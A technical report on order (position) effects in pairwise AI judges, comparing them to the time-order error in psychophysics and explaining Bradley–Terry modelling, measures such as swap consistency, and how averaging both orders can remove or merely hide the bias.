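# Order effects in pairwise AI judges and what psychophysics says about correcting them

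## Pairwise AI judges and the time-order error

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. Developers use these judges to rank AI systems and label training data, which would otherwise take many human raters. The verdict often depends on which answer comes first. AI researchers call this position bias, though a more neutral name is the order effect. Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, described a similar error in 1860 in people comparing lifted weights and named it the time-order error. Psychologists have studied it ever since, and the equations they use to model comparisons are close to the ones now used to turn AI verdicts into rankings and rewards.

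*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of an order effect. The chatbots GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B each answered a question about business etiquette in Japan, and OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the replies. Both were bulleted lists that covered greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. One also included dress code and a few words of Japanese, while the other included forms of address and indirect speech. When the dress-code reply came first, GPT-4 chose it as "more detailed and organized". When the order was swapped and the text left unchanged, GPT-4 chose the other reply, again for its detail and also for its wider range of topics.

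Models newer than GPT-4 also reverse their verdicts, even on pairs that have a right answer, whereas those two replies were about equally good. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers, planted one methodological flaw in a copy of each, and asked models which version was sounder. In one pair, the planted flaw was to leave certain failures out of a win-rate calculation. A frontier model that read the sound design first wrote that this exclusion "raises a red flag". When the sound design came second, the model wrote that the same exclusion handled the problem "perfectly". Such reversals were not rare. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in about 66% of single presentations, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

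Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested whether run-to-run randomness could explain these changes in verdict. They used four small open-weight judges, with each model always writing its most probable next word. Repeating the same order on 100 pairs changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. This rules out run-to-run randomness, but it does not show that order has a special effect, since rewording the prompt might also change a verdict that was nearly even.

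### Prompts, verdicts and their uses

Most judge prompts follow one pattern. The template of Zheng and colleagues gives the instructions first, then the user's question, then the answers of "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The instructions ask the judge to compare the answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. They also tell the judge to avoid position biases and not to let the order of the answers influence its decision, but GPT-4 still reversed many verdicts under this template when the answers were swapped. Ebadian and colleagues ask for reasoning, then A or B with no tie allowed, then a confidence of high, medium or low.

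In both templates, the top answer is always labelled A, so swapping the answers changes both the position and the letter of each one. The letter itself can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, they found that an early judge, Claude-v1, favoured the name "Assistant A". The term "order effect" covers any change in a verdict that comes from which item is first, whether the position or the letter causes it.

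The simplest way to read the verdict is to take only the written letter, which is a hard verdict. Another way is to use the probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels when it is about to write one. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) presented the two responses as options (A) and (B), ended the prompt with "The answer is:", and read off the log-probability of each label. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) did the same with the labels "1" and "2". Dividing each label's probability by the sum of the two gives a preference, such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. A hard verdict records only the winner, so it doesn't distinguish a preference of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

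For what follows it is convenient to restate a probability p as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds of zero mean an even choice. A probability of 0.6 gives log-odds of about 0.41, and 0.4 gives about −0.41. For a judge with two labels, the log-odds are the log-probability of one label minus the log-probability of the other, so anyone who can see the label probabilities can compute them.

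Written reasoning makes the probability of the judge's letter somewhat less informative. Once the model has argued for one answer, that probability is near 0 or 1, and it mostly reflects how strongly the argument favors that answer rather than how close the two answers were. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem and clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60% before training on them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, a 2025 paper, is also relevant to this problem.

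That paper measures how far apart a judge's two verdicts on a pair are when the order changes. The squared distance is always smaller without written reasoning, even in settings where the average distance is larger, which suggests that extreme reversals are rarer without it. However, Lee and colleagues found that reasoning consistently brought their AI labels closer to human preferences.

Pairwise verdicts have two main uses, one of which is ranking models on benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares pairs of submissions on 220 professional tasks and draws one judge for each comparison from a panel of three frontier models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company assigns the labels A and B at random to guard against position bias, then uses a statistical model to turn the wins into ratings. Pairwise verdicts also count toward the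 company's headline Intelligence Index, through a rating on another benchmark that makes up 15% of the index.

AI judges' preferences are also used to train models. A reward model learns from preference labels to score any answer, and its scores then guide the training of another model. When a model supplies the labels instead of a person, this is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Bai and colleagues introduced it, using 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled ones for helpfulness. A large part of the appeal is cost, since Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), lists position bias among the inherent weaknesses of AI feedback. Faults in the labels can affect the model being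 trained, even if that model never judged any answers itself.

### Fechner's observation

Psychophysics studies how sensations depend on physical stimuli, and its basic experiment is also a pairwise comparison. An observer lifts two weights one after the other and reports which was heavier. Fechner found that when the weights are equal, observers do not choose each position half the time. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* (Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer, 2020) recounts the same effect for the loudness of tones and the length of time intervals. The term "time-order error" now means the over- or underestimation of the first of two equal stimuli presented in succession.

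The error is positive when the observer overestimates the first stimulus and negative when the observer underestimates it. In people it is usually negative, so the second weight seems heavier. By the same convention, an AI judge's order effect is positive when the first answer gains from being first, as in the etiquette example. The sign is easy to get wrong when the prompt asks for the worse item. In some of their tests, Ebadian and colleagues ask which design is flawed. Leaning towards the first design then counts against it, so the order effect is negative.

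Psychologists still disagree about how much of the human time-order error comes from perception and how much from habits of answering. Order effects in AI judges resemble this error, but the resemblance does not yet establish a common cause. A language model also receives its two answers one after the other, in a single text. However, the words of the first answer remain available to the model until it gives its verdict, while an observer comparing two weights has put the first one down before lifting the second.

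### The difference model

Both fields start from the same picture of a comparison. Each item produces an impression on some inner scale, the impression is noisy, and the item with the larger impression wins. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave this picture its classic form in 1927. Suppose item i has the average impression μᵢ, item j has μⱼ, and each impression varies around its average with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. The difference between the two impressions is then also normal, with standard deviation σ√2, and

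P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. An item that leads by one standard deviation of noise wins with probability Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. Working backwards from observed win rates to the averages μ is called Thurstonian scaling.

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item has a positive strength π, and

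P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Writing λ for the logarithm of π turns this into a plain subtraction:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = λᵢ − λⱼ = d

The log-odds that an answer wins equal d, its quality minus the other answer's. Its probability of winning is therefore p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which is 0.5 when d = 0, 0.73 when d = 1, and 0.88 when d = 2.

The choice between the two curves rarely matters in practice. Noisy impressions also lead to the Bradley–Terry formula if the noise follows an extreme-value distribution instead of a normal one, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar. Rescaling d by about 1.7 keeps the two curves within 0.01 of each other. The logistic form suits AI judges better because label probabilities convert directly into log-odds. It also appears in reward-model training, where Lee and colleagues convert a reward model's two scores into a probability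 using the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores in place of λ.

With a human observer, the noise is visible when the same comparison gives different results on different trials. A judge that always writes its most probable letter doesn't vary in this way, so its label probabilities have to be used instead. The quantity d measures what the judge prefers, which may not be what is true. Some of the models in *Tampered ML* favoured flawed designs because they looked more specific or more conventional, and a perfect correction for order would not fix that error.

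### The constant order shift

Nothing in the difference model refers to order. The probability that i beats j depends on λᵢ − λⱼ, whichever item comes first, so Hellström and colleagues point out that Thurstone's simple version predicts no time-order error at all. The smallest repair is to add a fixed amount b in favour of the first item:

log-odds that the first-shown answer wins = d + b

Here d is the advantage of the first-shown answer, and it is negative if that answer is worse. The order shift b is the same for every pair. Two identical answers have d = 0, so the judge's log-odds on them equal b.

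*DIAL* (2026), a method for combining AI judges with a limited number of human comparisons, uses this extension. It treats display order as an extra variable in the Bradley–Terry model and cites Davidson and Beaver's 1977 statistical work for the idea. Hellström and colleagues also end their equation for human comparisons with a constant b, but they reserve it for response bias and explain the rest of the time-order error separately. The b for AI judges stands for any fixed shift, whatever its cause.

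If one answer is better by d = 1 and the judge has b = 0.5, the better answer has log-odds of 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, or probabilities of 0.82 and 0.62. The order changes the probability, but the hard verdict would be the same both times. With b = 2, the log-odds are 3 and −1, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, and the verdict flips. The more probable winner changes with the order whenever |b| is larger than |d|. A single flip, like the one over Japanese etiquette, is therefore weak evidence about the judge, because it could come from a large shift or from a small shift acting on two nearly equal answers.

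Whether b is constant has to be tested empirically. A judge's preference might instead depend more on the quality of the answer in one position than in the other, or depend on position only when the two answers are nearly equal. Each of these would produce a different pattern in the data and require a different correction.

### Removing an order effect and hiding it

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the results. How they are combined makes a large difference. For the judge above, with d = 1 and b = 2:

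- Averaging the log-odds gives (3 + (−1)) / 2 = 1, which is d.
- Averaging the probabilities gives (0.95 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.61, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.45.

The first method removes the order effect because b cancels, so the estimate of d would be the same for any b. With the second method, the estimate still depends on b. If b had been 4, the average probability would have been 0.52 and the apparent quality difference 0.08. A check for imbalance would not detect this, because neither position has an overall advantage any more and two identical answers come out at exactly 0.5.

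Hiding the order effect is common practice. Lee and colleagues average the two preference distributions, which is the second method. Artificial Analysis assigns the labels A and B at random, which gives the same expected win rate of 0.61 for this pair. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favour particular model families, reports the same tradeoff in its own panels: presenting each pair in both orders removes the effect of position but weakens the measured preference. The better answer still comes out ahead, so a single judge's ranking can survive, but the measured lead shrinks. If two judges both have d = 1 for the same pair of answers, the one with no order shift would give a win rate of 73% and the one with b = 2 would give 61%.

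## How large the order effect is in AI judges

The order shift b determines how much a correction must undo, but few studies report it. Most report how often a judge's verdicts change when the two answers swap places. That rate also depends on how random the judge is and how close the answers are in quality, so a judge with a large order shift can change its verdicts less often than one with none.

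### The measures in use

The most common measure is swap consistency, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls this position consistency. It doesn't show which position a judge favors, because a judge that always picks the first answer and one that always picks the second both score zero.

To capture direction, Shi and colleagues add a score called preference fairness. Suppose that, out of n pairs, the judge's two verdicts lean towards the first position in f pairs and towards the second position in s pairs. The raw score is

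s · s/(s + f) − f · f/(s + f)

and Shi and colleagues rescale it to run from −1 to 1. The expression looks complicated but equals s − f, so the rescaled score is simply (s − f)/n. A score of 0.2 means that pairs leaning to the second position outnumber pairs leaning to the first by 20% of the total. The sign runs opposite to that of the order effect. A score near zero may mean that almost no verdicts changed, or that many changed in opposite directions.

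Repetition stability measures randomness. It is the share of repeated runs of an identical prompt that gave the most common verdict, averaged over all prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports the share of runs that departed from the most common verdict and calls it the flip rate. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) uses the same term for the share of pairs whose winner changes when the answers swap places. To avoid confusion, this report calls a change between runs a repeat flip and a change between orders an order flip.

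The most direct measure of b is the first-choice rate on null pairs, which is how often the judge picks the first of two identical or equally good answers. With a constant order shift, this rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−b)), or 62% for b = 0.5 and 88% for b = 2. The rate is closer to 50% on ordinary pairs, where the answers differ in quality. Averaged over both orders, a judge with b = 2 picks the first answer 80% of the time when d = 1.5 and 63% of the time when d = 3. However, a judge that always writes its most probable letter will pick the first answer on every null pair if b is even slightly positive. Measuring the size of b therefore requires label probabilities or verdicts that vary from run to run.

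### What swap consistency mixes together

The table below applies the constant-shift model to four cases. "Sampled" means that the judge picks each letter at random according to its probability, so a preference of 0.7 produces that verdict in 70% of runs.

| Quality difference d | Order shift b | Two runs in the same order agree (sampled) | Swap consistency (sampled) | Swap consistency (most probable letter) |
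|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 80% | 73% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 74% | 38% | 0% |

A judge with no order shift scores 70% on the closer pairs (d = 1.5), while a judge with b = 2 scores 73% on the more lopsided ones (d = 3). Someone who compared only these scores would conclude that the judge with the order shift was slightly better. Switching off the randomness doesn't solve the problem, because both judges would then score 100% on those pairs. The order shift would go unnoticed until the second judge was given closer pairs, where its score would fall to zero.

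Repeating each prompt helps separate the effect of order from randomness. Let p₁ be the probability that an answer wins when it comes first, and p₂ the probability that it wins when it comes second. Two runs in the same order agree more often than two runs in opposite orders by exactly (p₁ − p₂)². With no order effect, this difference is zero, however random the judge and however close the answers. When there is an order effect, the difference also depends on how close the answers are. With b = 2, it is about 7 points when d = 3 and about 35 points when d = 1.5. A study therefore needs repeats to rule out randomness, and some measure of closeness to compare order effects between judges.

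### How much is randomness

Shi and colleagues ran such repeats in a study with 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. They compared the answers of 30 chatbots with those of Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions. They also compared 10 candidates with a human-written solution on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. The judges ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, so their individual scores are now mainly of historical interest.

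For a sample of the questions, each judge answered the same prompt three times with the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, set to 1. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave the same verdict in nearly every repeat, but 24% of its verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. GPT-4 was slightly more random. Its repetition stability of 97% implies that two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 6% of the time, compared with 18% for two runs with the answers in opposite orders. Randomness could therefore explain about a third of GPT-4's changed verdicts and almost none of GPT-4o's.

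Denney and DiGiuseppe found a similar result with a much newer model, JEV, a commercial model released in September 2026 that writes no text and returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. One task used 1,402 survey responses explaining how interest rates go up or down, and JEV judged which of two responses contained more knowledge. When they sent 493 of these requests again unchanged, JEV picked the same winner in 98.6% of them. When they swapped the order of the responses, the winner changed in 8.8% of pairs. Randomness therefore explains only a small part of the changes after a swap.

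Yagubyan found far more repeat flips, on pairs chosen to be close. The study used 29 questions, each with one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. When the judges scored the responses separately, these averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority verdict for the question. The median question had a repeat flip rate of 4% or 6%, depending on the judge, but for each judge, eight of the 29 questions had rates above 20%.

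These figures can reflect order effects as well as randomness, because Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two responses from run to run. A judge with a strong order shift would flip between runs even if it had no randomness. Order may therefore have contributed to the flips that remained at temperature zero, where the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes these flips to small numerical variations in the provider's systems. Answers do vary at temperature zero. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model that Denney and DiGiuseppe ran at that setting, returned the same answer to identical requests only 95% to 97% of the time. But one of Yagubyan's questions still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature zero, which is the rate a judge that always picked the same position would produce if the order varied in those runs too.

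Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred "response A" on 21 of the 29 questions and interprets this as a preference for the first position. The result is weak evidence for that, because response A always came from GPT-4o-mini and the judge may have favoured its own model's writing, which Yagubyan lists as a limitation. The more useful finding is that a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. Extra runs in a single fixed order would also reduce randomness, but the vote would settle on whatever verdict that order favours.

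### Differences between judges

Shi and colleagues used stepwise regression, which adds and drops variables according to how much they improve the fit, to find what predicted swap consistency and preference fairness. The judge, the task and the models that wrote the answers predicted both measures, but question length and total prompt length predicted neither. Answer length helped predict preference fairness but improved the fit very little.

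The differences between judges can be enormous even when everything else stays the same. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, gave three judges the same pairs of news summaries in both orders. The prompt asked for a single letter, A, B, or C for a tie, with no reasoning, and the temperature was zero. Among the pairs whose verdict changed with the order, the counts were:

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | First position won both times | Second position won both times | Other changes |
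|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The other changes are pairs that the judge called a tie in only one order. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs. If the counts cover the whole sample, swap consistency was about 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 67% for GPT-4o-mini and 86% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 is newer than GPT-4o-mini, so newer models do not always have smaller order effects.

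Zhang and colleagues also estimated a position term for each judge. Their estimates, converted to the order shift b, are about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With b = −4.7, a judge forced to choose between two equal summaries would pick the second 99% of the time. The exact sizes depend on the statistical model's assumptions, because hard verdicts do not measure how far apart the summaries were. The counts also cannot separate a preference for the second position from one for the letter B. The result may not hold for a prompt that lets the judge reason first.

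Position may affect DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as effectively unaffected because their range of plausible values for its position term includes zero. Of its 106 clear reversals, 68 went to the second summary, and a fair coin would produce a split that uneven only about once in 200 tries. The other 38 went to the first summary. With a constant order shift and no randomness, every reversal would go the same way, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash must have either some randomness left at temperature zero or an order shift that differs from pair to pair.

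Stronger models also show order effects. The results of Ebadian and colleagues imply that Opus 4.6 changed its verdict with the order on about 46% of their pairs of experiment designs, a much higher rate than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's on news summaries. This doesn't mean Opus 4.6 is the worse judge, because it had the hard task of spotting one planted flaw in a pair of designs that were otherwise the same.

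Judges also differ in how position affects them when they score a single text. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked six open-weight models to score a text by choosing from a list of descriptions, one for each score from 1 to 5. They rearranged the list ten times so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored position would therefore choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the top option 27.8% of the time and the bottom one 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B showed the opposite pattern, choosing the top option 11.5% of the time and the bottom one 31.4%.

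Model size did not predict how strong these leanings were. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no leaning, unlike its smaller relative, but Gemma-3-27B leaned more strongly than Gemma-3-12B. The effect was large enough to matter in use, since rearranging the list changed which of several candidate answers scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. This shows that models can favour a position in a list even when the options are scores rather than competing texts, though it is not an order effect between two answers.

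### Differences between tasks

GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B each leaned the same way on all four datasets that Xu and colleagues used. The direction is less stable in pairwise judging. Shi and colleagues measured preference fairness, which is 0 when a judge is balanced, positive when it leans towards the second answer and negative when it leans towards the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, while GPT-4 scored 0.02 on MT-Bench and −0.13 on DevBench.

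Those benchmarks differed in format as well as task, since the judges could declare a tie on DevBench but not on MT-Bench. However, which judge was more consistent also depended on the type of question within MT-Bench, where the format stayed the same. GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 on coding questions and less consistent on the others. A judge's order effect on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its order effect on another.

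Two surveys that Denney and DiGiuseppe used allow a closer comparison, because JEV judged short responses from members of the public in both. In the interest-rate survey, JEV leaned towards the second response by 0.036 on the probability scale. In the other survey, people predicted what would happen if the US government did not raise its debt ceiling, and JEV judged which of two predictions was more uncertain. Its average lean there was practically zero, at 0.003 towards the first prediction. Neither result is what you would expect from the warning by JEV's developer, TypeSafe, that the model leans towards the first option in a list.

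The share of verdicts that changed was nevertheless almost the same, at 8.8% for the interest-rate responses and 8.5% for the debt-ceiling ones. Across both surveys, unchanged repeats gave a different choice only 2% of the time, so randomness cannot explain most of the debt-ceiling changes. The order must have favored the first prediction in some pairs and the second in others, and these effects nearly cancelled out. An average b of about zero would therefore be accurate for this judge but miss most of its order effect.

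GPT-6 Luna seems to favor the first position on one task and the second on another. Denney and DiGiuseppe compared it with human raters on pairs of interest-rate responses. From the precision and recall they report, it picked the first response about 20% more often than the raters did, while the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B picked it about 20% less often. But when GPT-6 Luna was asked which of two European political parties was more right-wing, it chose the second more often than expert placements imply. The party evidence is weaker because each pair appeared in only one order, which depended on the parties' countries and names. Errors about certain countries' parties could therefore look like a preference for one position.

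Yagubyan's results suggest that the rate of repeat flips also depends on the kind of question, and that this dependence differs between judges. GPT-4o-mini had no repeat flips on ethics questions and 39% on coding questions, while GPT-4.1-mini had 27% and 22%. Both judges stayed below 5% on knowledge questions and roleplay. But there were only two to four questions of each kind, so these differences could easily be due to the particular questions, and Yagubyan's statistical tests did not rule out chance.

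### Close pairs

If the order shift is constant, order flips should occur mostly in close pairs. Shi and colleagues tested this by calculating how often each chatbot beat the fixed opponent and treating the distance from 50% as the quality gap. Swap consistency rose with the gap for every judge, although there were many exceptions.

Part of that relationship follows from how the win rate is calculated. Shi and colleagues count a changed verdict as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. A chatbot can reach a win rate of 90% only if at least 80% of its verdicts stay the same in both orders, so a large gap guarantees high consistency. The low consistency of evenly matched chatbots is better evidence because the calculation doesn't require it. A chatbot could win half its comparisons and lose the other half, with every verdict the same in both orders.

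JEV's probabilities allow a more direct test because they measure how close each pair was for the judge itself. Denney and DiGiuseppe sorted 27,367 pairs of interest-rate responses by the probability JEV gave to the response it chose. That probability can be below 0.5 because JEV could also rate the two responses as equal.

| Probability of the chosen response | Pairs | Winner changed with the order | Pull towards the second response |
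|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% | 0.110 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% | 0.072 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% | 0.026 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% | 0.008 |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% | 0.0005 |

The fifth of pairs that JEV rated closest accounted for about 84% of the order flips. JEV's swap consistency was 63% on those pairs and 98% on the rest, a larger difference than many studies report between judges. Sorting pairs this way requires informative probabilities, which not every model provides. On the party comparisons, 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of JEV's.

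The table also suggests that the order shift, b, shrinks as the difference between the responses grows. Even a constant shift would move extreme probabilities less than middling ones, because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1. A small constant shift should move a probability of 0.6 about 2.7 times as far as a probability of 0.9. In JEV's verdicts, however, the pull was about nine times as large between 0.50 and 0.70 as between 0.85 and 0.95. The calculation is approximate, partly because of the "equal" option.

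Order flips on close pairs had little effect on JEV's overall ranking. Denney and DiGiuseppe used the interest-rate verdicts to score each response, once from the original order and once from the reversed order, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.982. That ranking covered 1,402 responses of very mixed quality, each paired with twenty others. A benchmark of closely matched AI models would contain many more near-equal pairs, so the same judge would change its verdict on far more pairs.

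## What causes the time-order error in human observers

Human order effects vary, as JEV's do. Psychologists can study order effects more directly than AI researchers can, because they choose the physical size of each stimulus and so know exactly how much the two differ. Their experiments show that order biases people toward one position and also changes how much a given difference affects their judgement. Psychologists still disagree about whether one mechanism produces both effects.

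### The standard experiment

In a typical duration experiment, an observer sees or hears two intervals, one after the other, and reports which lasted longer. One interval, the standard, always lasts 500 ms. The other, the comparison, varies from trial to trial between 300 and 700 ms. The standard comes first on a random half of the trials. In *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues (2024) trace this design to F. Hegelmaier, who published a study of memory for line length in 1852, eight years before Fechner's book.

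The results form a curve called the psychometric function, which shows the probability that the observer calls the comparison longer than the standard at each comparison length. The curve is near 0 at 300 ms, rises in an S shape and is near 1 at 700 ms. The point of subjective equality is the comparison length at which the curve crosses 50%, where the two intervals seem equally long. The difference limen is half the distance between the lengths at which the curve crosses 25% and 75%. If those lengths are 460 and 540 ms, the difference limen is 40 ms. A steeper curve has a smaller difference limen, which means the observer can detect smaller differences.

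Order effects become visible when researchers plot a separate curve for each order. If an observer underestimates whichever interval comes first by 50 ms, a 500 ms standard presented first seems to match a comparison of 450 ms. When the comparison comes first, it has to last 550 ms to match. The two curves have the same shape but lie 100 ms apart, and this shift is the time-order error, or Type A effect.

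The Type B effect is a difference in slope between the psychometric curves for the two presentation orders. An observer might have a difference limen of 35 ms when the standard comes first and 50 ms when it comes second. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a Type B effect of −15 ms, and a negative value means the observer discriminates more finely when the standard comes first. The slopes can differ even when both curves cross 50% at the same point, so an observer can show a Type B effect without a time-order error.

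Many researchers pool the two orders into one curve, which confuses the two effects. If each order has a difference limen of 40 ms but the curves lie 100 ms apart, the pooled curve has a difference limen of about 57 ms, so the observer seems less sensitive than they are in either order. Pooling also hides any difference in slope, and Ellinghaus and colleagues suggest that this is why the Type B effect received so little attention.

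### The Type B effect

Lillie J. Martin and Georg E. Müller noticed the Type B effect in 1899. Their observers lifted two weights and judged whether the second was lighter or heavier than the first. The observers were right more often when the standard weight came first. Few researchers followed this up for about a century.

Ellinghaus and colleagues combined 20 studies of duration with six studies of other stimuli, such as brightness and line length. For durations, the difference limen was on average 0.61 standard deviations lower when the standard came first (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.82). For the other stimuli, it was 0.86 standard deviations lower (0.65 to 1.07). The effect is therefore not limited to judgements of time, although the evidence outside duration comes from few studies.

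The effect was weaker when the standard lasted less than 500 ms. The standardised difference was then −0.23, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with −0.67 for longer standards. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana had argued that the Type B effect in one influential experiment came from fitting the wrong kind of curve. Ellinghaus and colleagues reply that the studies they combined used many methods of analysis, so one faulty method is unlikely to explain the overall result.

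The simple difference model cannot produce a Type B effect. In that model, the observer subtracts the second impression from the first and compares the result with a criterion. Moving the criterion away from zero creates a time-order error, just as the constant order shift b does for an AI judge. But lengthening the comparison stimulus by 50 ms changes the difference by the same amount in either position, so the curves for the two orders are equally steep. Extra noise in the memory of the first stimulus doesn't make the slopes differ, because both orders include one first impression and one second impression and so have the same total noise. The slopes can differ only if the weight the observer gives a stimulus depends on its position.

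Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, tested the difference model in another way. They reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories and found little support for two common assumptions, that choosing between two intervals is free of bias and that it leaves the observer's sensitivity unchanged.

Yeshurun and colleagues also tested the prediction that observers should be √2 times as sensitive to a faint signal with two intervals as with one. With one interval, the signal raises the impression by some amount δ, against noise of σ. With two intervals, one of which contains the signal, the difference between the impressions is +δ or −δ. These values are 2δ apart, while the noise grows only to σ√2, which gives the predicted factor of √2. Yeshurun and colleagues compared the two-interval task with two successive yes-or-no judgements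 that had the same timing, and rejected the prediction for their own observers.

### The sensation-weighting model

The Swedish psychologist Åke Hellström developed a model in which the two stimuli count for different amounts. It extends a model from 1954 by Walter Michels and Harry Helson, who had found that the second stimulus affected people's difference ratings more than the first did. The model gives the apparent difference d between the stimuli, which is positive when the first seems greater:

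d = k{[s₁ψ₁ + (1 − s₁)ψᵣ₁] − [s₂ψ₂ + (1 − s₂)ψᵣ₂]} + b

Here ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the sensations that the two stimuli would produce on their own. Before the observer compares them, each one moves towards a reference level, ψᵣ₁ or ψᵣ₂, an internal norm built up from earlier stimuli. This level usually lies near the middle of the range or slightly below it.

The weights s₁ and s₂ control how far each sensation moves. A weight of 1 leaves the sensation unchanged, 0.5 moves it halfway to the reference level, and 0 replaces it with the reference level. A weight above 1 moves the sensation away from the reference level, which is a contrast effect. The factor k converts the result into the units of the response scale. The term b stands for response bias alone, unlike the b for AI judges.

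To find the time-order error, let both stimuli produce the same sensation ψ and let both reference levels equal ψᵣ. The first bracket becomes ψᵣ + s₁(ψ − ψᵣ) and the second becomes ψᵣ + s₂(ψ − ψᵣ). Subtracting them leaves

time-order error = k(s₁ − s₂)(ψ − ψᵣ) + b

If the second stimulus has the larger weight, s₁ − s₂ is negative. Without response bias, the error is then negative for stimuli above the reference level, zero at that level and positive below it. The reference level tends to lie below the average stimulus, which explains why the error is usually negative in people. With response bias, the error at the reference level equals b, and the sign changes at a slightly different point.

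The same weights produce the Type B effect. When the standard comes first, the observer detects changes in the second stimulus, so the difference limen is proportional to 1/s₂. When the comparison comes first, it is proportional to 1/s₁. The ratio of the first limen to the second is therefore s₁/s₂.

### A worked example

Hellström and colleagues estimated these weights for intervals marked by two brief flashes of red light. For a standard of 1,000 ms, the first interval had a weight of 0.43 and the second had a weight of 0.73. The reference level was about 864 ms, and a response bias of about 15 ms favoured the answer "first longer". They measured everything in milliseconds, which makes k equal to 1. For two equal intervals of 1,000 ms, the error is

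(0.43 − 0.73) × (1,000 − 864) + 15 ≈ −26 ms

The first interval seems shorter even though the response bias favours it. A comparison interval seems equal to the standard at about 965 ms when it comes second and about 1,060 ms when it comes first. The fit gives difference limens of about 160 ms when the standard comes first and 270 ms when it comes second. The fitted model explained only about 15% of the variation in individual measurements, so these numbers describe an average tendency rather than any particular observer.

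Rearranging the model shows what the unequal weights add to the difference model. With one reference level for both positions,

d = k · (s₁ + s₂)/2 · (ψ₁ − ψ₂) + k · (s₁ − s₂)/2 · (ψ₁ + ψ₂) + [b − k(s₁ − s₂)ψᵣ]

The first term depends on the difference between the stimuli, the second depends on their sum, and the third is a constant. With the weights above, the apparent difference in milliseconds is 0.58 times the real difference, minus 0.15 times the sum, plus 274. The table shows the apparent difference for two pairs, assuming that the weights and reference level stay the same for shorter intervals.

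| First interval | Second interval | Difference term | Sum term | Constant | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ms | 1,100 ms | −58 | −315 | 274 | −99 |
| 1,100 ms | 1,000 ms | 58 | −315 | 274 | 17 |
| 600 ms | 700 ms | −58 | −195 | 274 | 21 |
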